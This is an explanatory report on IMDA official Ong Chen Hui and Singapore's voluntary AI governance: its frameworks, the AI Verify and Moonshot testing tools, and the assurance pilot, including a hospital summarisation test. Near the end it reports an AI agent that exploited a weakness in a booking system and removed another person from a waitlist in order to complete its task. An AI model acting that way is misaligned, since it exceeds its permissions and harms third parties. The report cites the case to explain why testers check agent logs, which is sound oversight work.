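# Ong Chen Hui and Singapore's voluntary approach to trustworthy AI

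## Who Ong Chen Hui is and what she has said about AI governance

Ong Chen Hui is a computer scientist and public official in Singapore. She is an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for the digital and media industries, where she heads the Business and Technology Group (BizTech). Engineers in her group built AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that organisations use to check AI systems against 11 governance principles. Singapore's AI policy relies largely on published guidance and tools of this kind, but Ong's association with the tools does not mean that the policy is hers.

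IMDA both promotes and regulates its industries. In its *Digital Leaders Showcase* (2025), the agency says it regulates telecommunications and media "to safeguard consumer interests while fostering a pro-business environment" and works on data protection through the Personal Data Protection Commission. *Ng Cher Pong*, the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) conference's profile of IMDA's chief executive, lists economic developer first among the agency's four roles. The officials who write guidance for AI companies therefore answer to the same chief executive as those who help the companies grow.

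A voluntary framework is published guidance that organisations may follow, with no penalty for ignoring it. For example, IMDA offers a starter kit on its *AI Verify* page for testing applications built on large language models, and calls it "a set of voluntary guidelines". Binding regulation has legal force and is backed by penalties or other enforcement. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act is binding, as is the EU's AI Act, which is also a horizontal law, meaning one statute that covers AI across all sectors. AI assurance is the testing and documentation that give outsiders reason to believe a company's claims about its AI system.

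### Career and present post

Ong came to AI from cybersecurity. *Dr Ong Chen Hui*, a first-person profile on the Singapore University of Technology and Design website, lists a doctorate in computer science under the Singapore-MIT Alliance and earlier work in risk assessment, malware analysis and security monitoring. She was a principal member of technical staff at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, and then chief technology officer for Asia-Pacific and Japan at Trustwave, a security company then owned by the telecoms group Singtel. Her work at Trustwave included consulting and research on vulnerabilities in industrial control systems, cars and 5G networks, according to RSA Conference's *Ong Chen Hui*. Security researchers attack systems to check whether their makers' assurances hold, and AI testers now do similar work. The similarity is suggestive, but her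 CV is weak evidence of her views on law.

At IMDA she first ran technology development as a cluster director, responsible for research and industry programmes in AI, communications and "trust technologies", meaning tools for privacy, security and verification. By December 2023 she was an assistant chief executive. She has kept that post since Ng became chief executive in November 2025, and the programme of a Singapore technology conference in May 2026 gave her the same title. The Singapore Government Directory's undated *BizTech Group* page lists her as head of the group.

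### Who does what inside IMDA

A different assistant chief executive, Denise Wong, is mainly responsible for AI policy. She leads the Data Innovation and Protection Group and "oversees AI governance policy and the development of responsible AI frameworks", according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Denise Wong* (2025). She is also deputy commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission, so the official in charge of the voluntary AI frameworks also enforces a binding statute. Wong does not make policy alone, and in an interview with Roy Choudhury (2024), *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, she described working closely with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

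Ong's official biography on Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page credits her with developing AI Verify and Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for evaluating large language models, and with launching the Digital Trust Centre. In her SUTD profile, Ong writes, "I also lead engineering teams that develop technology products", and gives AI Verify as one of two examples. The programme for a 2024 conference, IMDA's *ATxAI*, lists Thomas Tay, an assistant director in her group, as responsible for developing the AI Verify toolkit. IMDA's *From Labs to Policy* (2025) describes how Seok Min, a technical research lead under Ong, and her team built the first Moonshot prototype within weeks, working with an intern, product managers and software engineers. Companies had been asking which language model suited them and how to tell whether an application was safe. The article does not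 mention Ong, and its remarks about defining how countries develop and deploy AI responsibly are Seok Min's.

Ong started the Digital Trust Centre, which funds and carries out research into trust technologies. Lam Kwok Yan, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University, has served as its executive director. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that came out of a meeting of scientists in Singapore, lists Lam as a contributor affiliated with "Singapore AISI", the country's AI safety institute. Through the centre, then, Ong has been involved in the science of AI safety as well as in software for companies.

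The work of the two groups overlaps. IMDA lists a Tech Policy team within BizTech, under Arisa Siong, and the OECD's profile of Ong, *Ong Chen Hui*, includes "AI Governance" among the emerging technologies whose industry and research base she develops. According to the Cyber Week biography, she also chairs the AI Verify Foundation, the not-for-profit IMDA subsidiary that looks after the testing tools. The foundation's executive director, Lee Wan Sie, is also IMDA's cluster director for AI governance, according to ATxSG's *Speakers & Moderators* page for 2026. Ong plainly works close to policy and may well help shape it.

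A public official who builds a tool for voluntary use is carrying out her government's choice, so Ong's work doesn't show whether she personally favors the voluntary approach. She may agree with it, she may have argued for it in private, or she may think binding rules should come sooner than her ministers want. Only her own words could show what she thinks.

### Her public record, 2021 to 2026

Ong's fullest statement in her own words is in *Dr Ong Chen Hui, Cluster Director, Biztech Group* (Liew, 2021), an interview for GovInsider, a publication about technology in government. She said her most impactful project of the year was turning the Model AI Governance Framework, Singapore's voluntary guidance on responsible AI, into a testing framework. She said AI should be "safe, fair, robust, and explainable", and that measurable tests of those principles would give consumers and other stakeholders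 "verifiable proof that the AI functions as claimed". Her team was working on a first usable version, and she wanted the tools and frameworks "stress tested to ensure they are easy to implement". IMDA launched AI Verify the following year.

Ong is making a fairly specific case for assurance. A principle such as fairness does little for a customer who cannot check it, so someone has to turn it into a test whose result others can inspect. Ong's standard is that the system functions "as claimed", which leaves open who decides what a company must claim. A voluntary framework leaves that largely to the company and its customers, while a statute could set a minimum. Her argument applies in either case, because a regulator enforcing a law would need measurable tests at least as much as a buyer does. In the interview, she does not discuss whether or when to introduce such a law.

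Ong emphasises adoption throughout the rest of the interview, with testing as one of the things that make it possible. "I am responsible for industry development in frontier digital technologies," she told Liew, and most of her answers concern 5G grants, pilot projects and getting research into companies. She said new technologies "need to be commercially viable for companies to deploy them sustainably", and businesses need enough knowledge to enter new fields with confidence. She also brought up GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, a year before ChatGPT came out. She wanted to "move past the hype" and look at what such models could do, their "associated problems" and the uses that would bring Singapore tangible benefits. In an item from about the same period, IMDA's *The Buzz Behind BizTech*, she described the agency's research efforts in AI and trust technologies, and there too the declared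 aim was Singapore's long-term competitive advantage.

Her next statement on AI came in December 2023, when IMDA and two research bodies announced a two-year, S$70 million programme to build a language model for Southeast Asia. In the press release, which Thian and Hirdaramani quote in *Singapore to channel US$52 million into building capacities*, she called language "an essential enabler for collaboration" and said IMDA wanted to "foster industry collaboration across borders" by investing in talent and in models for regional languages. The statement concerns industrial policy, not regulation.

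On 31 May 2024, Ong sat on a panel at ATxAI, a conference that IMDA organises, with Lam, Yonghua Lin of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Petri Myllymäki of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, and Elizabeth Kelly and Akiko Murakami, then the heads of the American and Japanese AI safety institutes. The topic was "science-based approaches to AI safety" and how to close the gap between growing capabilities and the safeguards they call for. Denise Wong was IMDA's speaker on a separate panel earlier that morning, which covered misinformation and deepfakes and the question "where along the spectrum of regulation should we position ourselves". The printed programme lists only topics and names, so it doesn't show what Ong said.

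In April 2025 Ong took part in the Singapore Conference on AI, the meeting behind the research agenda to which Lam contributed. The contributors' list includes her as "Chen Hui Ong", alongside researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several safety organisations. Singapore Conference on AI's *Chen Hui Ong* (2025) is a short biography, again about industry, research and the AI Verify toolkit. On 28 and 29 May she was a moderator at ATxSummit, the main event of the ATxSG conference. ATxSG's *Dr Ong Chen Hui* page lists that role and describes her career, but includes no session title or remarks. The undated Cyber Week page is also a biography.

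The 2024 division of labour recurred at ATxSummit in May 2026. Ong moderated a discussion of robots and other AI systems with bodies, which was to cover "what standards and safeguards are needed for widescale adoption", according to the abstract in ATxSG's *Embodied AI*. The next day Wong moderated the session on governance, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Google's head of public policy among the speakers. Its subject, according to ATxSG's *Building AI's Guardrails*, was how guardrails move "from theory to enforcement". Both sessions appear in ATxSG's *Video On Demand* catalogue, so Ong's spoken record is larger than her printed one. However, moderators mostly ask questions, and a question about safeguards is only weak evidence of Ong's own views.

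Her most recent publication is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, released in July, to which she was one of more than 100 contributors. Wong and Siong also contributed, and Lee sat on the steering committee. The paper is described in its text as "not a policy document", but its executive summary is relevant to voluntary rules. According to the summary, many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers adopt good practice. This could suggest that voluntary adoption has fallen short, but the passage does not call for legislation, and incentives can take many forms. Ong's role as a contributor also does not show that she endorses any particular statement in the paper.

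### Which parts of the position are hers

Ong has said that companies should be able to show outsiders, through measurable tests, that their AI does what they claim, and that the tools for this must be easy to use. She has also said that businesses need confidence and a commercial reason before they take up new technology. Her job invites people to assume she thinks governments should start with voluntary frameworks and testing, and hold off on binding AI law until they know what works, but she is on record for only part of the view about voluntary frameworks and testing.

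Her work suggests that she thinks testing is worthwhile even before the law requires it. She put engineers on testing tools when no general AI law in Singapore required anyone to use them, and she chairs the foundation that looks after those tools. This is weak evidence that she wants legislation to wait, because many people who favour early legislation also want good tests to exist first.

People other than Ong made the claims about timing and law. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said in 2024 that Singapore had no immediate plans for overarching AI laws, according to *Singapore's Twin Engine Approach to AI Regulation*, a commentary carried by Magzter. In her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* in May 2026, Teo also objected that "too often, safety is framed as being in tension with innovation." Wong spoke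 of balancing "economic opportunities with public safety and trust" in her interview with Roy Choudhury. Lee told the 2026 summit that trustworthy AI depends on rigorous testing, independent validation and credible assurance, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

There is no known published statement in which Ong argues for or against early binding regulation of AI, though recordings of her panels may include one. Without such a statement, the argument for guidance before law can be attributed only to Teo, Wong, Lee and the agency they speak for.

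## The case for voluntary guidance before binding law

Lew Chuen Hong, then IMDA's chief executive, briefly made the case at the AI for Good conference in July 2025, when the moderator asked about Singapore's "light touch". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *How to make AI governance fit for purpose?* (2025), Lew answered that policymakers are ultimately after trust, not "regulation per se", and that "just enough guardrails" around a new technology give people the most room to use it. Jennifer Bachus, an American official on the same panel, had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Lew did not make that argument. He thinks guardrails help adoption, which leaves open whether they should be guidance or law.

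He also said that "light touch actually requires extremely heavy lifting", because besides laws, governments need research on safety and testing, open-source tools and guidelines worked out with industry, and technical standards that other countries would use too.

### From trust to law, step by step

The argument begins with the adoption of AI. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, Teo (2024) described citizens who want more protection from AI and businesses that fear protection will hinder innovation. She rejected this trade-off as "zero-sum thinking" and said that "good governance enables sustained innovation". For example, she said that many employers in Singapore did not yet intend to use AI in recruitment, mostly because they worried about biased outcomes. If she is right, distrust is keeping the market for AI hiring software small, and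 a company that could show its software was fair would find more customers.

Lew's phrase "just enough" implies that guardrails also have drawbacks. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, warned that badly targeted requirements could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. But she did not want to leave safety to users. She compared them to IKEA customers, who rely on the company's tests of a couch because they cannot set safety conditions themselves. Policymakers therefore have to work out where to make requirements mandatory and where industry could organise itself, perhaps with help from insurance.

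Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute. Lew told the 2025 panel that the frontier of AI had moved a long way in six months and would do so again in the next six. *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the Civil Service College journal ETHOS that presents the views of the digital ministry and IMDA, similarly argues that no government can anticipate every risk and that "prematurely passing laws may lead to questions about their effectiveness and drawbacks". Neither Lew nor the article explicitly says that guidance is easier to revise, but the pace of change favours guidance only if an agency can reissue a document faster than a parliament can amend an act.

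Teo's main argument about timing is that safeguards should be tested before they become law. She said in 2024 that when companies first sold cars to the masses, nobody understood all the risks or knew all the measures that could reduce them. People had to identify, develop and validate measures such as speed limits, seatbelts and airbags, which now work together. Doing the same for AI would provide "a much stronger basis for new laws and regulations". Regulators would need measurable tests as much as the consumers Ong had in mind in 2021, and rules must be "practical and enforceable", according to the ETHOS article. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, Teo (2025) extended her argument to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. She said government trials show how agents behave and sometimes fail, and therefore which guardrails they need.

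Teo was arguing about the order in which to do things, not against law. In 2024 she called regulations "a necessary and insufficient response", and put them alongside research and practical tools.

The last part of the argument is Singapore's size. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, wrote in an explainer on AI Verify that the country is likely to be a "price-taker" in AI governance, like a trader too small to move the market price. This is the think tank's interpretation, not an official's. If it is right, a separate Singaporean law would burden companies without much changing how foreign developers build their models, while guidance aligned with other countries' rules could help local firms sell abroad. Lew said he did not want the world's AI ecosystem to fragment.

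In February 2026, Teo compared Singapore's position on AI to running its airport. Singapore builds neither Boeing nor Airbus aircraft, but it has to care how others build and maintain them because millions of people pass through its air hub. The comparison helps explain why a small state should work on AI safety, but it is a weak argument for voluntary rules because aviation relies heavily on binding ones. Teo seems to accept this, as she said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

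### The 2019 and 2020 frameworks

The Personal Data Protection Commission published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The two guiding principles of both editions are that AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put human safety and well-being first. The guidance is for companies that deploy AI, and covers their internal governance, how much humans are involved in decisions, how data and models are managed, and communication with the people affected. For example, a company decides how closely a person should supervise a system by considering the probability and severity of harm.

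The second edition came with a self-assessment checklist and a collection of company case studies. Companies could see what good practice looked like and compare their own practices with it, but nobody else had to check their answers.

### The generative AI framework of 2024

In May 2024 IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation extended the guidance to systems that produce text and images. Their *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* has nine dimensions and addresses governments and researchers as well as companies. Accountability, incident reporting, and testing and assurance are the three dimensions most relevant to whether voluntary guidance can achieve what binding law would.

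The framework divides accountability according to how much control each party has. It borrows this approach from cloud computing, where providers and customers agree in writing on who secures which layer. Model developers should lead in drawing up similar agreements for AI because they know their models best. Deployers have duties too, such as downloading open models only from reputable platforms to avoid tampered copies. According to a footnote, the details "will need to be worked out gradually".

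Agreements of this kind will not cover every harm, so the framework adds safety nets for users. Some developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already begun to cover customers against certain copyright claims. For less clear cases, the framework suggests that governments consider updating their laws, and cites two EU directives meant to make it easier for people to prove that an AI product harmed them. It also raises the possibility of no-fault insurance, which pays regardless of who is to blame. Here the guidance itself points towards law, because a voluntary code gives an injured person no right to compensation.

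The framework recommends that developers let outside researchers report weaknesses before an incident occurs, then repair and publish them within a fixed period, customarily 90 days in software. After an incident, companies should have internal processes for reporting and repair, and should notify the public and governments where the severity and AI's role warrant it. The framework calls for a threshold for formal reporting but does not set one. It suggests that companies report to trusted information-sharing bodies, as they do in cybersecurity, and to authorities "where required by law". As one reference point, it describes the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days. Without a threshold or a duty to report, a company can keep an incident quiet.

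Under the framework's proposals for testing and assurance, outside testers would at first use the same benchmarks as developers. Standards bodies could later codify the methods so that results are comparable across models. The framework also calls for industry bodies and governments to build up a pool of independent testers and "eventually" a system to accredit them. IMDA announced such a scheme in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The framework's models for this approach are finance and healthcare. It says companies typically conduct audits to show that they comply with regulations, though more of them now see outside audits as a way to win trust. These precedents suggest that assurance grows well where law creates demand for it, but it is less clear how far it grows without such law.

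The other six dimensions are broader.

| Dimension | What the framework asks, and of whom |
|---|---|
| Data | Policymakers clarify how privacy law applies and bring the parties to copyright disputes together; developers control the quality of training data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Developers and deployers adopt common safety practices and disclose data sources, test results, known risks and intended uses, much like a food label |
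| Security | Developers build security into every stage and create new tools, such as filters for malicious prompts |
| Content provenance | Publishers and platforms support watermarks and records of origin; policymakers help the public understand them |
| Safety and alignment research | Governments, companies and safety institutes invest more and coordinate across borders |
| AI for public good | Governments and employers widen access and train workers; developers work on energy efficiency |

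Two of these also leave room for later rules. Under trusted development, policymakers could define risk thresholds above which models face additional oversight, and the most powerful models will need "greater transparency to government". On provenance, technical measures will probably need enforcement too, according to the framework, because people can remove watermarks. The framework also supports Teo's point about evidence. Benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, "still fall far short" of a robust safety assessment.

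### The agentic AI framework of 2026

Teo launched another framework, for AI agents, at Davos on 22 January 2026. An agent can update a customer database or make a payment, so its mistakes take effect directly. The launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the aim as guardrails that still leave "space for innovation".

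IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is written for deployers and has four dimensions:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** Organisations choose suitable tasks, give each agent only the tools and data it needs, and tie its identity to a responsible person or department.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** They divide duties among managers, engineers, security staff and users, settle obligations with suppliers by contract, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.
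- **Implement technical controls and processes.** They test agents before deployment, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** They tell users what an agent can do and what data it can reach, and train staff to supervise it without losing their own skills.

One case study describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The example is useful to other companies, though it is Dayos's own account.

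IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. The new version covers risks that arise when several agents interact, such as pricing agents that drift towards higher prices without being told to collude. It distinguishes companies that provide agent platforms from those that build systems on them, to make responsibility easier to assign. It also has more on automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a machine that has worked well before, and suggests monitoring how often and how quickly human reviewers overrule an agent.

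These revisions are fairly good evidence that guidance is flexible. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is, and works with a description of common features. A statute would need a firmer definition, because companies would have to know whether it applied to them. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of academic work on the subject, Raji and Bashir (2026) found that Singapore's framework appeared to be the only formal one devoted to agentic AI. Singapore could publish early partly because it did not have to settle the definition first.

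### How well the argument holds

The claim that trust drives adoption is empirical, but its defenders offer little data for it. Lew stated it as a premise. Teo's recruitment example supports it, but other companies have not waited for guardrails. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the consultancy KPMG in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025, before Singapore's agentic framework existed. Adoption might have been faster with more trust, and a company's decision to deploy an agent is little evidence of whether its customers trust it. Even so, competition and the hope of savings can evidently drive adoption on their own.

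If customers cannot tell which companies follow the voluntary framework, they have no more reason to trust those companies than the ones that ignore it. With independent testing, customers could see the difference, which is why so much of the case for voluntary guidance depends on assurance. Customers would also have to ask for the results and be willing to take their business elsewhere.

Companies have the most reason to follow voluntary guidance when they would suffer from their own mistakes. A firm whose AI agent deletes its production code bears most of the loss, so much of the agentic framework is advice in the firm's own interest. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on a rejected job applicant or the public. The 2024 framework suggests updating the law where risks have a "disproportionate impact on society as a whole". By October 2026 Teo herself was calling AI companies' existing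 safeguards insufficient, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Her immediate concern was malicious users who switch to openly available models, and guidance for responsible companies can do little to stop them.

Guidance can be faster than law, but this advantage is easy to overstate. IMDA revised its agentic framework within four months, but its generative AI framework came out a year and a half after ChatGPT. Singapore can also legislate quickly when the government knows what it wants, as Teo noted in February 2026, citing a new law on harmful online images. Lack of knowledge is therefore a better reason to delay binding law than the slowness of parliaments. In July 2026, Teo said the risks of AI agents were still "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

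The lack of reliable tests is a strong argument against early legal standards for how safe or fair a model must be, since enforcing them would require such tests. It is a weak argument against early duties to report serious incidents, disclose what testing a company has done or name a responsible manager, which a regulator could enforce while the science is still immature.

Singapore's officials are right that innovation and trust need not conflict. A bias check that persuades employers to buy hiring software serves both. But they also talk about balance, which would be unnecessary if there were no trade-off. The 2024 framework refers to a "careful balance" between protecting users and driving innovation, and IMDA warns in the agentic framework that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". An agent that must wait for approval at each step is safer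 but less useful. Lew's "just enough" is probably the most accurate version of the claim, since some guardrails increase adoption, but beyond a point that nobody in this debate has measured, more of them reduce it.

The claim that governance helps innovation doesn't favour voluntary guidance in particular. If guardrails build trust, a modest legal minimum might build more of it, because customers would know that every company had to meet it. Teo and her colleagues therefore need the argument about missing evidence to justify delaying law, and that argument weakens as testing improves.

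## What the testing programmes check and what they have found

AI Verify, the toolkit that Ong's engineers built, is meant to let people check a company's promises about its AI. The company tests its own system and gets a report that customers, business partners and auditors can read. IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation have since added programmes for language models, outside testers and AI agents, none of which the original toolkit covered.

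### How AI Verify works

AI Verify had eight principles at launch in May 2022 and now has 11. For each one, the framework sets out an outcome, processes for achieving it, and evidence that a company has followed them. Under transparency, for example, one process is to write an in-house policy on what to tell consumers about the AI system, and the evidence is the policy document. The company marks each of these process checks "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 of them.

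| Principle | What the company should be able to show | Process checks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People affected by the system get appropriate information about it | 15 |
| Explainability | The company can assess what led to a decision | 1 |
| Reproducibility | The system performs consistently, and an independent party can get the same results | 10 |
| Safety | The company has identified and reduced the risks of harm | 17 |
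| Security | Outsiders cannot get at the system or its data, change them or disrupt them | 14 |
| Robustness | The system still works when it meets unexpected input or manipulation | 10 |
| Fairness | The system does not unintentionally discriminate | 6 |
| Data governance | The company manages the quality and origin of its data | 4 |
| Accountability | Particular people and bodies in the company answer for the system | 14 |
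| Human agency and oversight | People can oversee and control the system at the right points | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people and the planet | 6 |

Eight of the 11 principles have only process checks, which mostly establish that a document exists. This is better than a bare promise, but a company with an excellent security policy can still have poor security.

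For fairness, explainability and robustness, the toolkit also runs technical tests on the model itself. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates these tests with an invented company and a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

The explainability test estimates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. The mock model has eight inputs, including income, age, gender and race. To test robustness, the toolkit alters the test data and runs the model again. The mock model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, and the report suggests remedies such as adding noise to the training data. This test measures only the drop in accuracy, so a model that was equally inaccurate on both sets of data would look robust.

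For the fairness test, the company chooses a sensitive attribute and a metric. The sample uses gender and the false discovery rate, which is the share of applicants the model put in a given class who did not belong there. The rate differed between the two gender groups by four percentage points for one class and one point for the other.

The toolkit then combines everything in a report. The invented company had evidence for 32 of the 85 process checks in the framework at the time, had not implemented 29, and marked 24 as not applicable. For the checks it had not implemented, the report describes the possible risks and recommends improvements. This makes the report more useful to a buyer than a brochure, because the buyer could ask about the 29 missing checks.

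However, the report has no pass mark. If the company considers the gap between gender groups negligible and acceptable, the report recommends no further action. The only recommendation under the chart that includes race and gender is that the company consider sharing these factors with stakeholders. A lender could complete the exercise with a model that relies on race, although a careful reader of the report would find out.

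Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information acknowledged these limits from the start. In *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), it stated that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. Companies run the tests themselves so that their data and models stay in-house. They also set their own benchmarks, according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's website from the time of the launch. The article describes self-assessment as a start and expects independent testers, certification bodies and shared industry benchmarks to follow.

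The toolkit also could not test language models. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), it supported only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A credit model gives one of two answers, and the lender can eventually check its records to see which was right. But a chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable ways, so testers first have to decide what counts as a good answer.

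### Tests for language models

In October 2023, IMDA and the foundation opened the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, where companies could try out ways of testing language models. It brought together model developers, application developers and outside testers, according to *Singapore*, a note on the launch by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Marketing-Interactive reported that, in one project, IMDA planned to use Anthropic's models and research tools to adapt red teaming to Singapore's languages and cultures.

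The sandbox's common reference was AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a draft survey of existing tests. It sorts them into five categories: general capabilities, performance in fields such as law and medicine, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks such as offensive cyber skills, and undesirable uses such as misinformation. A tester can ask a model a fixed set of questions, or have people or another model probe it for weaknesses. A formula, a person or another model then scores the answers.

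The catalogue recommends that developers test every language model before release for at least bias, factual accuracy, toxic output, robustness and data governance. The foundation also found relatively few tests for law, medicine and finance, and called for more tests designed for particular contexts.

Project Moonshot, released in May 2024, combined benchmarks and automated red teaming in one open-source tool. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of a benchmark item, a true-or-false question on whether nasi lemak is an Indian rice dish with braised chicken. The answer is false, because nasi lemak is Malay. A model trained mainly on Western text might get this wrong, so local benchmarks are useful. But a model that answers such questions correctly can still fail when a bank connects it to customer records, and benchmark scores for the model alone would not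 reveal this.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The pilot, launched in February 2025, moved from testing models to testing the applications that companies build with them. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for this change. First, the tolerance for errors depends on context, and a hospital can accept far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk. Second, applications are more complex because they connect a language model to other data and software, any of which can fail.

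IMDA and the foundation paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered 10 industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Twelve applications were for internal users and five were for external ones, and 12 had a human in the loop. Each application had to be live or about to go live. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application, a rule that addressed AI Verify's reliance on self-assessment. The pilot covered only technical testing, not how well a company managed its AI.

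Choosing what to test was difficult. Most deployers were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and content safety, but the details depended on the application. On its sandbox page, the AI Verify Foundation quotes Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, who called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part" and said it was hard to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

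Testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the content safety of applications for external users. They mostly built test data for each application, and many added red teaming or simulations of unusual situations. This is slightly awkward for a toolkit like Moonshot, which relies heavily on benchmarks.

The two most popular ways to judge the results were human review and a second language model. People are too slow to review everything, while a model can judge thousands of answers but makes mistakes. The AI Verify Foundation therefore recommends using model judges only if they are carefully designed and calibrated against human judgements. It also recommends checking both the intermediate steps of an application and its final output.

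The report most strongly emphasises the need for human experts at every stage. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) lists designing the tests and interpreting the results among the experts' tasks. This makes testing harder to expand than if it relied on software alone, because specialists who can recognise a dangerous medical summary also have patients to see.

### The Changi General Hospital test

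One published case involved an application that Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. The application uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude to extract facts such as the number and size of polyps, then recommends follow-up according to American clinical guidelines. The hospital hoped to deploy it widely without having someone check every summary.

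According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital was worried about wrong facts in a summary and recommendations that departed from the guidelines, either of which could harm a patient. It also doubted whether the off-the-shelf metric it had been using to score summaries matched experts' judgement.

SoftServe, a digital consulting company, replaced the single score with separate checks. The hospital's staff and medical experts prepared correct answers for about 100 anonymised reports from past patients. SoftServe's software compared eight facts and the recommendation in each of the application's summaries with those answers. SoftServe calculated accuracy separately for each fact and for the recommendation. It also converted the clinical guidelines into computer rules, so it could check whether a recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

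The hospital and SoftServe have kept the accuracy figures confidential but published some of what they learned. Sometimes the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A test of recommendations alone would have missed these errors, and with a different patient the same kind of error could change the advice. In other cases the reason for a recommendation was unclear. SoftServe's own rules also omitted a few unusual cases, so the test needed correcting as well as the application.

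SoftServe concluded that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting them all at once. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because SoftServe had used the one-at-a-time method in preparing the reference answers.

The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application listed the facts in a form software could compare. The case study also suggests that the application quote the passage behind each fact, so that a reviewer could check it quickly, and give a confidence score, so that doubtful cases went to a person. SoftServe also wanted to calculate how many expert-labelled reports would be enough, because 100 could not capture the variety of real ones. Even if an application made no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen reports, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 1,000 reports, the limit would be about 0.3%.

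The exercise is a good example of how testing can help a deployer. It took about 30 hours of staff time, cost little in computing, and gave the hospital a much clearer idea of where its application might fail. The published case shows patients and other hospitals how to test such an application, but not how often this hospital's application is wrong.

### The Starter Kit and the standing sandbox

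IMDA drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the consultation draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The current kit adds bias in decision-making. It explains how to choose relevant risks, test for them and decide whether the results meet a threshold. Moonshot includes the kit's core benchmarks. The recommended practices include reporting confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have affected a score, and examining failures individually.

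In October 2026 IMDA released another kit, for AI agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reported that it covers not only the outcome but also the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and whether it respects its permissions. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class, which found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the agent secured a place could count this as a success. Testers therefore have to read the logs of what an agent did, and the kit recommends monitoring and retesting after deployment, AsiaOne reported.

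The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Announcing it, Teo said that AI applications "are being used on us without having been properly tested" (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). She hoped companies would develop "soft" standards as a basis for formal ones.

Deployers and testers choose each other, sometimes after an introduction from the foundation, and publish a case study within three months, but nobody certifies the application. The rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* leave the participants largely in control. Test results stay confidential, and IMDA receives them only if a participant asks and IMDA agrees. Regulators may observe unless a participant keeps them out.

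By May 2026 the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). That count starts in February 2025, so it includes the pilot and implies about 13 more applications in the following year. The programme is small compared with the number of companies using AI.

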